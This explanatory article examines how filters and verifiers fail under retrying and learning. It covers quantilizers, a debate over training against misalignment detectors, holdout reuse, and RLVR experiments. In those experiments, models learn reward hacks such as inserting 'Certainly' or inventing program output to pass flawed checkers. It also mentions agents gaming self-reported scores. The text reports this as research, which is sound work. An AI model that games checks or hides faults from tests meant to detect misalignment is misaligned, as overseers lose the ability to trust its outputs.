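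Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, an agent can run up points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited this difference in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players in two of the tasks. In the third, which used a hopping robot, a quantilizer that picked from the top 1% did much better than imitation. The limit reduces harm, but it does not make the top-scoring actions any better than ordinary ones.

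MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. Each choice can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/*q*, so five choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as it was before selection. The same applies to a filter that checks each step of a long task separately.

A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a forum post about quantilizers, suggests building one today by training a language model to imitate trusted behaviour, estimating the score that marks the top few per cent, and using rejection sampling to keep only actions above that score. A simpler version draws *n* actions and takes the best. This also limits how much more likely any action can become. An action can win only if it is among the *n* draws, so it becomes at most *n* times as likely as before.

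Another commenter asks whether a very capable AI could fill the list of proposals with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action, so that a random pick from the top would probably hit one of them. The reply is that the proposals come from a model of trusted people, not from the AI under suspicion. That answers the objection only while the source of proposals stays fixed. The filter can multiply the share of any one kind of proposal by at most 1/*s*, but nothing limits the share itself, and a generator that shifts toward whatever passed last time can keep raising it.

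## Does retrying until something passes raise the share of wrong answers?

Retrying can raise the share of wrong answers even if the generator and the filter stay the same. On a single task, an answer that passes is as likely to be wrong on the first attempt as on the thousandth. But most systems work on many tasks and retry only the ones where nothing has passed yet. Easy tasks tend to get a passing answer early, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where passing answers are more often wrong.

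### Fifty easy tasks and fifty hard ones

Suppose a generator gets 80% of its attempts right on each of 50 easy tasks and 2% on each of 50 hard ones. The filter accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The system stops working on a task as soon as the filter accepts an answer.

On an easy task, 80% of attempts produce a right answer that is accepted, and 2% produce a wrong answer that is accepted (the filter accepts 10% of the 20% that are wrong). So 2 in every 82 accepted answers, or 2.4%, are wrong. On a hard task, 2% of attempts produce an accepted right answer and 9.8% an accepted wrong one, so 83% of accepted answers are wrong. Retrying changes only the mix of easy and hard tasks among the accepted answers.

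| Attempts allowed per task | Easy tasks with an accepted answer | Hard tasks with an accepted answer | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 12.6% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 49.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 21.8% |
| 10 | 50.0 | 35.8 | 30.9 | 36.0% |
| No limit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 42.7% |

Each rejection is evidence that a task is hard. After two rounds, about 41 tasks are still open, and 39 of them are hard. Of the answers that pass in the first round, 12.6% are wrong. That share rises to 65% in the third round and 83% by the tenth, because almost no easy tasks are left. Raising the limit from one attempt to ten adds about 14 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

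The filter in this example misses 10% of wrong answers on both easy and hard tasks. A larger share of the answers it accepts on hard tasks is wrong because the generator produces so few right answers there.

### A ceiling for weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues found the same rise in code written by language models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few original tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests as the filter and counted a program as right only if it also passed the extended tests. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

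One exercise was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the code passed.

If a model can retry without limit, its accuracy is the share of its passing programs that are right, averaged over the exercises. In the example above, that ceiling is 57.3%. Retrying therefore improves on the 41% the generator gets right with a single attempt, but it can never match a generator that gets 60% right the first time. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower ceilings, often below the single-attempt, unfiltered accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models.

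Most of the gap between models came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ exercises and 128 of the 321 from MBPP+, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were right, and on these exercises the link between a model's ability and its ceiling was stronger. The ceiling is uncertain for the weakest models. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, made 1,000 attempts at each HumanEval+ exercise and still had no passing program on a substantial fraction of them, so it is unknown how many of its eventual passing programs would have been right.

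Wrong programs that passed the original tests also broke style rules more often than correct programs did, on all four measures Stroebl and colleagues tried. They had asked the models to follow simple rules, such as a naming convention, a maximum line length or a comment on every line. Hard exercises may explain part of the difference, since they produce a disproportionate share of the wrong programs that pass, and their code may be longer and the rules harder to follow.

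### How many attempts are worth making?

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right answer one point and each unanswered exercise zero, and subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per exercise 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit from 1 to 200 attempts. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts scored best.

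A single task can't have a best limit of, say, five attempts. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) shows why, with a formula for the expected gain from raising the limit from *n* attempts to *n* + 1. With free attempts and a penalty of *L*, the gain is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ × [(1 − *b*)*r* − *Lbp*].

The first factor is the chance that the filter has rejected all *n* earlier attempts. The second is the expected score from one attempt, which does not depend on *n*. The system should keep trying until something passes if that score is positive, and never start if it is negative. Limiting the number of attempts makes sense only when tasks differ and the system can't tell them apart.

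In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, if each accepted wrong answer loses four points, an attempt at an easy task is worth an average of 0.8 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.72 points. An attempt at a hard task is worth 0.02 − 4 × 0.098 = −0.372 points. The first round gains 17.4 points. The second round loses 9.9 points because only 9 easy tasks remain, along with 44 hard ones.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Best limit on attempts | Score at the best limit | Score with ten attempts |
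|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 38.7 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 17.4 | −68.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | −192.5 |

Many benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and a missing answer, as in the first row. Unlimited retrying looks best on such a benchmark, but it would be a bad policy for a company that has to repair every faulty program it ships.

Stroebl and colleagues also fitted a model with two levels of difficulty to the HumanEval results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In the fitted model, 58% of the exercises are easy, Llama gets 87% of its attempts right on these and 13% on the rest, and the tests miss 25% of wrong programs. With these values, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises from 16% after one attempt toward 28% as the number of allowed attempts grows. For penalties between 0.7 and 2, the best limit is three attempts or fewer.

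Code Llama, Meta's older family of coding models, and Cohere's Command models did not fit the pattern well. Their share of errors rose much more slowly with extra attempts, and their best limits on attempts were much higher, especially when the penalty for a wrong answer was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason.

One possible reason is that a weaker generator also makes many errors on the easier tasks, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong starts higher and rises less. If the generator in the example got only 20% of its attempts at the easy tasks right, that share would start at 45% and end at 56%. With a penalty of one, the best limit would rise from two attempts to three. Because that increase is small, this reason can be only part of the explanation.

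### Giving up on hard tasks

A single retry limit doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks. If the system in the example knew which tasks were hard, it could skip them and retry the easy ones until something passed. With a penalty of four, it would score 43.9 points instead of 17.4. When it retries every task up to ten times, 303 of its roughly 364 attempts go to the hard tasks, where they produce 6 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

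Even without a penalty, giving up on hard tasks can help a model solve more tasks overall when the number of attempts is limited. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) considers how to divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks. If a model solves a task with probability *q* on each attempt, then attempt *k* + 1 is the first to succeed with probability *q*(1 − *q*)ᵏ. This probability is small for very hard tasks, which the model will probably fail again, and for very easy ones, which it has probably solved already. The best division therefore gives more attempts to tasks of medium difficulty. However, of the 221 papers Bae surveyed on dividing attempts or other computing effort, at least 13 give the hardest tasks the most attempts.

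In practice, it is hard to know which tasks are hopeless. Bae replayed stored attempts at math, coding and proof problems, using a related model's record on the same problems as a guide. This raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%, but the gain almost disappeared when the filter accepted 5% of wrong answers. If a model gets 2% of its attempts at a task right, 71% of the answers such a filter accepts are wrong.

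### Tasks that only look easy

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the two-difficulty example's suggestion that wrong answers should be rare on tasks where a model often passes. The paper audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software tasks used for training. A small model tried each task eight times, and at least 26% of its 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong. This count is cautious, because a patch counted as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before.

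Wrong patches made up between 19% and 36% of the passing patches whether the model had passed a task once or all eight times, so they were not concentrated on tasks it rarely passed. In the example, the share would be 83% on hard tasks and 2.4% on easy ones.

One likely reason is that the pass count is a poor measure of difficulty. A hard task with weak tests can look easy because wrong patches keep passing. The miss rate can also be higher on tasks that really are easy. Iyengar found that a language model used to check patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. Either effect would make the share of wrong answers among accepted ones start higher and rise less with retries than in the example.

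Other findings suggest a steeper rise. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to math, knowledge and reasoning problems. The judges accepted a smaller share of right answers on hard problems, often because they had made a mistake while solving the problem themselves. The share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend with difficulty. As a result, even more of the answers that pass on hard problems are wrong.

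Tests can also reject correct patches, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentions. In a sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found such tests in 74% of the tasks the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. When correct patches can't pass, retrying mostly gives wrong ones more chances to pass.

### Do stronger generators get more errors past the filter?

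Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at a higher rate, but Iyengar, in a 2026 replication, reports that the rate rises with a model's ability. On HumanEval, the false positive rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by false positive rate almost matched the ranking by ability (a rank correlation of 0.97).

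These results look contradictory, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the accepted error share, while Iyengar measured the miss rate. The two are linked by

accepted wrong answers / accepted right answers = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*p* / *r*].

A stronger generator makes fewer wrong proposals, which lowers the first factor, but a larger fraction of those wrong proposals pass, which raises the second. The table combines Iyengar's two miss rates with invented base rates and assumes that every correct program passes.

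| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals (*b*, invented) | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong proposals that pass (*p*) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Passing proposals that are wrong | 11.9% | 3.3% |

The stronger generator's wrong answers are 21 times as likely to pass the filter as the weaker generator's, but its ratio of wrong to right proposals is only 1/81 as high. A smaller share of its accepted answers is therefore wrong.

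Iyengar's HumanEval and MBPP results come from reanalyzing the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so they are not independent evidence. Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs from three other models for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and found the same ordering.

Zhou and colleagues found independent support using language models as the filter. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, missed 32% of the wrong math answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared the generators on problems that each had got wrong at least once, so the gap is not just due to strong models failing on different problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot.

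A filter can therefore help a weak generator more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. The larger model was still more accurate, as we would expect if a smaller share of a stronger generator's accepted answers are wrong.

For filters that give a score, the higher miss rate may come from where the pass mark is set. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model using 19 reward models, which score answers by how good they seem. With a fixed pass mark, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about what chance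 would give. The large model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. A test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so its users have to measure the miss rate again whenever they change the generator.

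## What changes when the generator learns from the filter's verdicts?

A generator that learns from rejections can get more proposals past the filter without making more good ones. AI safety researchers have debated this problem for tests that detect misaligned models, which pursue something other than what their developers intended. Suppose a company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. It also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail.

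The company could use rejection sampling, which saves the test for the end. It would train a model using a random idea from the list, test it, and start again with another idea if the model failed. Of every 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. It takes five or six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

The company could instead use the test during training and penalise the model for failing. If a small adjustment is enough to make any misaligned model pass, training will probably find it. Nearly every model will then pass, and a passing model's chance of being aligned will be close to the original 10%. The test is the same as before, but its miss rate will have risen from 10% to nearly 100%.

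The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do. People often discuss both cases under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Those who favour saving the test for the end reply that redrawing until something passes doesn't involve aiming at anything.

### Objections to the 50% figure

The calculation gives each idea an independent chance of working. Ideas from a single research community share assumptions, and alignment itself may turn out to be easy or hard, so many of them could succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and 1.2% if it comes on the third, because each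 failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. A company that keeps going until something passes will get an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as it would without the test.

Supporters of saving the test accept that it only helps if some ideas work and others don't. They expect such a mix even if alignment is easy. But the test helps much less if the ideas tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do, retrying until something passes gives an aligned model 18% of the time.

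There is also little to gain when few ideas work. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. Supporters also accept this. They were arguing against the view that a company whose detector finds misalignment must either stop developing AI or train against the detector. Several weak tests could also add up to a strong one. Passing ten tests of this quality would raise the chance of alignment from 1% to 91%, but only if the tests' mistakes were independent.

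Researchers are partly adaptive, since they use earlier models' scores to choose the next idea. This is arguably still much closer to drawing at random than training is, because training uses the score to guide every small adjustment to the model. In machine learning, people do overfit to the data they use to choose between models, but usually much less than to the data they train on.

### The case for training on the test

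Other researchers object that keeping the test out of training is not always the better choice. As in the comparison of weak and strong generators, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by *r*/*p*, so the odds after a pass also depend on the odds before it.

If the company keeps its test out of training, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test and *r*/*p* is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. Training on the test could make it worthless, with *r*/*p* equal to 1, and still give better odds if more than half of the models it produced were aligned. Because training on the test lowers *r*/*p* but may raise the odds before the test, the company has to estimate both effects.

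Training could raise the share of good models. Developers already train language models on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as another model's rating of how good an answer looks. Supporters point out that the resulting models behave well in most situations. Early training might also matter more than late training, if a model's values become harder to change as it grows more capable. Cost also favors training, because a company that can afford only one run cannot discard a model that fails, and in the example 82% of models fail.

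Several proposals try to get some of both benefits:

- The company could learn from failed runs which ideas to drop, instead of drawing from the same list again.
- It could train on some tests and hold others back. This works to the extent that the tests it holds back catch different faults.
- When a detector finds misbehaviour, the company could work out which general principle the model broke and teach that, instead of penalising the one case.

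Critics answer that without a test held back from training, nobody can tell whether training removed the misbehaviour or just the visible signs of it. Both sides agree that a test is weak evidence about a model trained to pass it. They disagree about how often such training produces good behaviour anyway, and training experiments have had mixed results.

### Retraining on whatever passed

A generator can drift toward a blind spot even if nobody penalises it for failing. Suppose developers take the generator of the running example, collect the proposals that the filter accepts, and retrain the generator until it produces the same mix. They then repeat the process. Each round multiplies the share of every kind by its enrichment, *e*(*x*)/*s*, so after *t* rounds the share of kind *x* is proportional to

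*D*(*x*) × *e*(*x*)ᵗ.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule of the same form for image generators. Users see several versions of an image and pick one, and their picks become training data for the next generator. When users choose from a very large number of versions, each round multiplies an image's share of the output by its appeal divided by the average appeal. When they choose from four, as on Midjourney, no image can become more than four times as common in one round.

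The table applies the rule to the running example. The filter stays the same throughout.

| Rounds of retraining | Good proposals | Plainly bad | Disguised bad | Miss rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28.5% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 83% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 99% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 99% | 90.5% |
| 20 | 87.4% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99% | 91.1% |
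| 40 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% | 99% | 94.4% |
| 60 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 99% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99% | 99.0% |

The first two rounds cut the share of bad proposals from 30% to 2.5%. After that the generator slowly gets worse. The filter accepts 99% of disguised proposals but only 90% of good ones, so the ratio of disguised to good proposals grows by about 10% each round, and the two are equally common after about 40 rounds.

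The acceptance rate rises throughout. If the current rate is *s*, the next round's is *s* + Var/*s*, where Var is now the variance in the chance of acceptance over all proposals. The algebra is the same as the algebra that gave *p* + Var/*p* for a second run of the filter. Variance is never negative, so the rate can't fall, and a developer who tracked only this rate would see steady improvement over a hundred rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for the average appeal of images.

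After *t* rounds, the generator proposes the same mix that would survive *t* runs of the filter. Running the filter 40 times would leave only about 20 of the original 1,000 proposals, which somebody would probably notice, but a retrained generator makes 1,000 new proposals each round. The 1/*s* limit on enrichment holds within each round but not across rounds, so disguised proposals can go from 1.5% of the total to nearly all of it.

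How fast this happens depends on how many good proposals the filter rejects. If the filter accepted 60% of good proposals instead of 90%, disguised proposals would become as common as good ones after about eight rounds.

The model also assumes that the generator learns kinds of proposal and keeps making new examples of them. If the filter is deterministic and the generator only copies the exact proposals that passed, everything passes from the second round on, and the share of bad proposals stays at 2.7%. A language model retrained on accepted programs will usually write new ones, so the drift is possible, but the kinds would not be as clearly separated as they are here. The model also can't produce new kinds of proposal, because a kind that starts at zero stays at zero.

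### Which bad kinds take over?

If the filter accepted 80% of disguised proposals instead of 99%, retraining would nearly eliminate them, because the filter accepts good proposals at a higher rate, 90%. Disguised proposals would fall to 0.7% of all proposals after ten rounds and 0.02% after 40. The miss rate would still climb from 5% to 80%, because nearly all the remaining bad proposals would be disguised. So a rising miss rate does not by itself mean that a learning generator's output is getting worse.

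In the long run, only the kind with the highest chance of acceptance survives. A bad kind therefore takes over if the filter accepts it more often than every kind of good proposal the generator makes; exceeding the average for good proposals is not enough. Suppose a tenth of the good proposals belong to a kind that passes 99.5% of the time, while the average over all good proposals is still 90%. The share of bad proposals then rises to about 14% after 50 rounds and slowly falls again, and nearly all proposals end up being of that one good kind. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that a generator retrained only on users' picks converges to the most appealing images it could make at the start, and all other images disappear.

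*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that seems more reassuring. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward, with a filter that sometimes rewards wrong answers. The paper compares this process to natural selection. Wrong answers die out if the pass rate *r* is higher than the miss rate *p*, and take over if it is lower. As long as *r* is higher, a less accurate filter only slows the learning.

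The running example starts with *r* at 90% and *p* at 5.9%, so by this condition the bad proposals should die out. They take over instead, because the filter accepts some wrong answers 1% of the time and others 99% of the time, while Rad and colleagues' model assumes the same chance for all of them. After two rounds of retraining, *p* is 99%, and the condition now predicts that bad proposals will spread. Rad and colleagues do note that both rates can change during training and that their equation gives the direction only at each moment. Anyone who relies on the condition therefore has to keep measuring *p* on the generator's current output.

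Their equation also suggests that a rare blind spot may take much longer to spread than in the table, because the speed of change contains the factor [*b*(1 − *b*)]², which is tiny when bad proposals are rare. The share of bad proposals would change more than 100 times more slowly at 2% than at 50%. In the retraining model, the difference is only about 13-fold.

Mixing in data from a fixed source limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a generator retrained on a mixture of users' picks and reference data stays within a bounded distance of the reference. In the running example, if 10% of each round's training data comes from the original, unfiltered generator, disguised proposals level off at about 25% of the total instead of taking over. If half of the data does, they level off at 2.1%. The drawback is that the generator keeps making plainly bad proposals, about 14% of the total,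 but the filter catches nearly all of them.

A stricter filter may not help when the generator learns from its verdicts. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a generator that estimates a linear relationship from a small set of real data and then produces artificial data from its estimate. A verifier with a slightly wrong estimate of the same relationship accepts the data points that fit its own estimate, and the generator makes a new estimate from those. The first rounds can help because the verifier removes random errors, but the generator's estimate eventually converges to the verifier's, including its mistakes. Making the verifier stricter changes how quickly this happens but not the final estimate. The table above shows the same early gain and later loss, but the cause there is a rare kind of bad proposal, while here it is a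 bias that affects all of the verifier's judgments.

### How much can a generator learn from a verdict?

The number of different sets of feedback a generator could receive limits how much it can adapt, so a generator that gets very little feedback can't adapt much. Retraining, however, gives the generator a large number of verdicts.

Suppose a generator uses no randomness, works on a single task, receives only a "no" after each rejection and stops at the first "yes". It reaches a fifth attempt only after four noes, so its fifth proposal is always the same. Its designer could therefore list all its proposals before the filter gives any verdict. If a generator uses random numbers but draws them all at the start, its list of proposals is also fixed before the first verdict.

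The company that saves its alignment test for the end is such a generator if it learns only that each model failed. Its researchers could have planned the same sequence of models in advance, even if they feel they are responding to the failures. The sequence can still be harmful, because the second model could be the first with its fault better hidden.

If the generator continues after a "yes", its next proposal can depend on which of its earlier proposals passed. There are two possible histories after one verdict, four after two and 2ⁿ after *n*. A filter that returns scores instead of yes/no verdicts allows more histories, since each score can take many values.

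Every additional possible history of verdicts gives the generator another chance to hit on a proposal that gets through by luck. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a limit on this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If any particular proposal has at most a probability *β* of getting through by luck, and the feedback could lead the generator to at most *M* different proposals, then the proposal it ends up making has at most a probability *Mβ* of getting through by luck. They call this a description-length argument, because the logarithm of *M* is the number of bits needed to write down the feedback.

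Suppose a filter consists of secret tests on randomly chosen inputs, and a program counts as bad if it fails on at least 5% of all possible inputs. A bad program passes *N* tests with probability at most 0.95ᴺ. The table shows how many tests are enough to keep the chance of any bad program getting through in 50 attempts below 1%.

| What the generator hears | Different proposals it might make | Tests that are enough |
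|---|---|---|
| Only "no", stopping at the first "yes" | 50 | 167 |
| "Yes" or "no", stopping at the fifth "yes" | 2.4 million | 376 |
| "Yes" or "no" after all 50 attempts | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 766 |
| A score with 100 possible values | 10⁹⁸ | 4,490 |

The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible histories, so 50 yes-or-no verdicts are manageable. Each verdict adds about 14 tests, and each score adds about 90. Written reasons add far more. A 20-word comment with 1,000 options for each word could be any of 10⁶⁰ messages, so it adds about 2,700 tests. These figures are for the worst case, where the generator makes the best possible use of all the feedback it receives, and fewer tests will often be enough.

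The limit covers only bad proposals that get through because of which tests happened to be drawn, not those that get through a blind spot every possible set of tests would share. In the running example, a generator can get a disguised proposal through without any feedback if its list includes one. The limit also helps little when a developer retrains a language model, because a thousand verdicts per round already allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ histories.

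### Reusing the same test data

Data analysts run into this problem when they reuse a holdout set, the data they keep aside to check their results. The holdout set should filter out patterns that exist only in the data the analyst started from. But if the analyst uses each result to decide what to test next, patterns that exist only in the holdout set can start getting through.

Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables for predicting a yes-or-no label. All the data are random, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst keeps the variables that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, combines the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and tests the result on the same holdout set. After this single round of learning from the holdout set, the measured accuracy is over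 63%. It is inflated because the analyst selected variables that each happened to correlate slightly with the label in the holdout set.

A second paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), compares how much data different methods need to prevent this when answering *m* questions to a given accuracy. Each answer is an average, such as the share of cases that a model gets right. The last column shows how the amount of data grows when *m* goes from 100 to 10,000.

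| How the analyst gets answers | Data needed grows with | Growth for 100 times as many questions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions chosen in advance | log *m* | 2 times |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | *m* | 100 times |
| Adaptive questions, random noise added to each answer | √*m* × (log *m*)^1.5 | 28 times |
| Adaptive questions, a method too slow for most real data | log *m* or (log *m*)^1.5 | 2 to 2.8 times |
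| Questions in *r* rounds, adapting only between rounds | *r* × log *m* | 2 times |

Adding noise helps because it hides the accidents of the particular data set while leaving real patterns visible. The slow method does much better, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. This seems unavoidable, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, any method that answers more than about *n*² adaptive questions from *n* data points must be that slow.

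A filter can get around this barrier by revealing less about the holdout set. In the holdout paper, Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it repeats the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. It gives a noisy version of the holdout result only when they differ. It can answer a number of questions exponential in *n*, as long as the analyst overfits fewer than about *n*² times. In the simulation with random data, it correctly reported that the predictions were no better than chance, to within the 4 percentage points its settings allowed.

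Machine-learning competitions use a similar idea. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a "leaderboard principle" that researchers only care whether a model beats their previous best. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt use this principle to design a leaderboard that changes a score only when a new submission is clearly better. Its worst-case error grows with the cube root of log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's grows with √*k*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the Ladder's worst-case error by 1.3 and an ordinary leaderboard's by 10.

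In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents even less to learn from. The agents trained models on eight data sets and were told only whether each new model beat the best one so far. The first model always counts as an improvement, so only one sequence of feedback can lead to the first improvement, while about 14 million can lead to the seventh within 50 submissions. With 5,000 examples in the holdout set, the guaranteed margin of error widens only from 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement to 4.7 for the seventh. The agents' models were as good as those of agents that saw full scores, or better.

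Agents that did see full scores hardly overfitted either, although the worst-case theory allows it. Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because successful strategies are short. They had a language model compress each agent's strategy into 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A new agent given only this summary and the training data performed nearly as well. A summary that short can't encode many accidental features of the holdout set. When they gave agents access to the holdout data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents scored more than 10% better on the holdout set than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a new agent worked from the short summary.

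*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a larger gap for AI agents in machine-learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final submission by its score on the real test, instead of its score on the data the agent had used for its search, raised the share of submissions that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This overstates the damage from reuse, because choosing the best of many submissions by test score also favors those that were lucky on the test. Some of the gap also came from bugs that inflated scores and from agents that gamed their self-reported scores, and limiting feedback would fix neither problem.

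## What have experiments with learning generators found?

Most experiments on learning generators train a language model by reinforcement learning, using a filter's verdicts as rewards. Machine-learning papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the usual method compares these attempts only with one another. An accepted attempt gets a reward of 1, whether its answer is right or wrong, and a rejected one gets 0. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the filter accepts one of four attempts, that attempt gets a score of +1.73, which makes the model more likely to produce it again, and the other three get −0.58 each. If the filter accepts all four or none, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

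### Random errors and learnable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers perfectly, so the researchers could add errors to the filter and still know the model's true accuracy. Both models began at about 20% accuracy and trained for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each problem.

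Some of the added errors were random, meaning the filter accepted each wrong answer, or rejected each right one, with a fixed probability. Others were systematic, meaning they depended on what the answer contained. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

| Errors added to the filter | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
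| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning. Qwen lost only 3.4 percentage points with a filter that accepted half of all wrong answers. The delay can still matter when training time is limited. OLMo, for example, lost 13.5 points from random rejections.

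The models learned to avoid systematic rejections. In an extreme case, the filter rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose much as usual.

Filters that consistently accepted the same kind of wrong answer did lasting damage. When the filter accepted near misses, nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps. All the attempts in a group then received the same reward, so learning plateaued. When the filter accepted answers containing "Certainly", the models began otherwise ordinary reasoning with the word, and learning also plateaued. When it accepted answers containing "python", they learned to write out a small program and invent its result. Training rewarded this habit on every problem, and the models lost the arithmetic ability they had started with.

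The same pattern appeared in three repeated runs of the main experiments and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Why the initial miss rate did not predict the outcome

A filter's miss rate stays the same whatever the model does if the misses are random, but it can change as the model learns if they are systematic. For example, a filter that accepts any answer containing a certain word has a low miss rate while the word is rare and a 100% miss rate once every answer contains it.

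To find a better predictor, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a filter that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They also measured each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average score that a perfect filter would give to answers containing it. This is positive if answers with the phrase are right more often than other answers to the same problem, and negative if they are right less often.

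| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but rewarding the first led to a plateau and rewarding the second led to a collapse. The model tends to write "to the result" while adding numbers correctly, so rewarding that phrase preserved some useful behaviour. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat them without answering.

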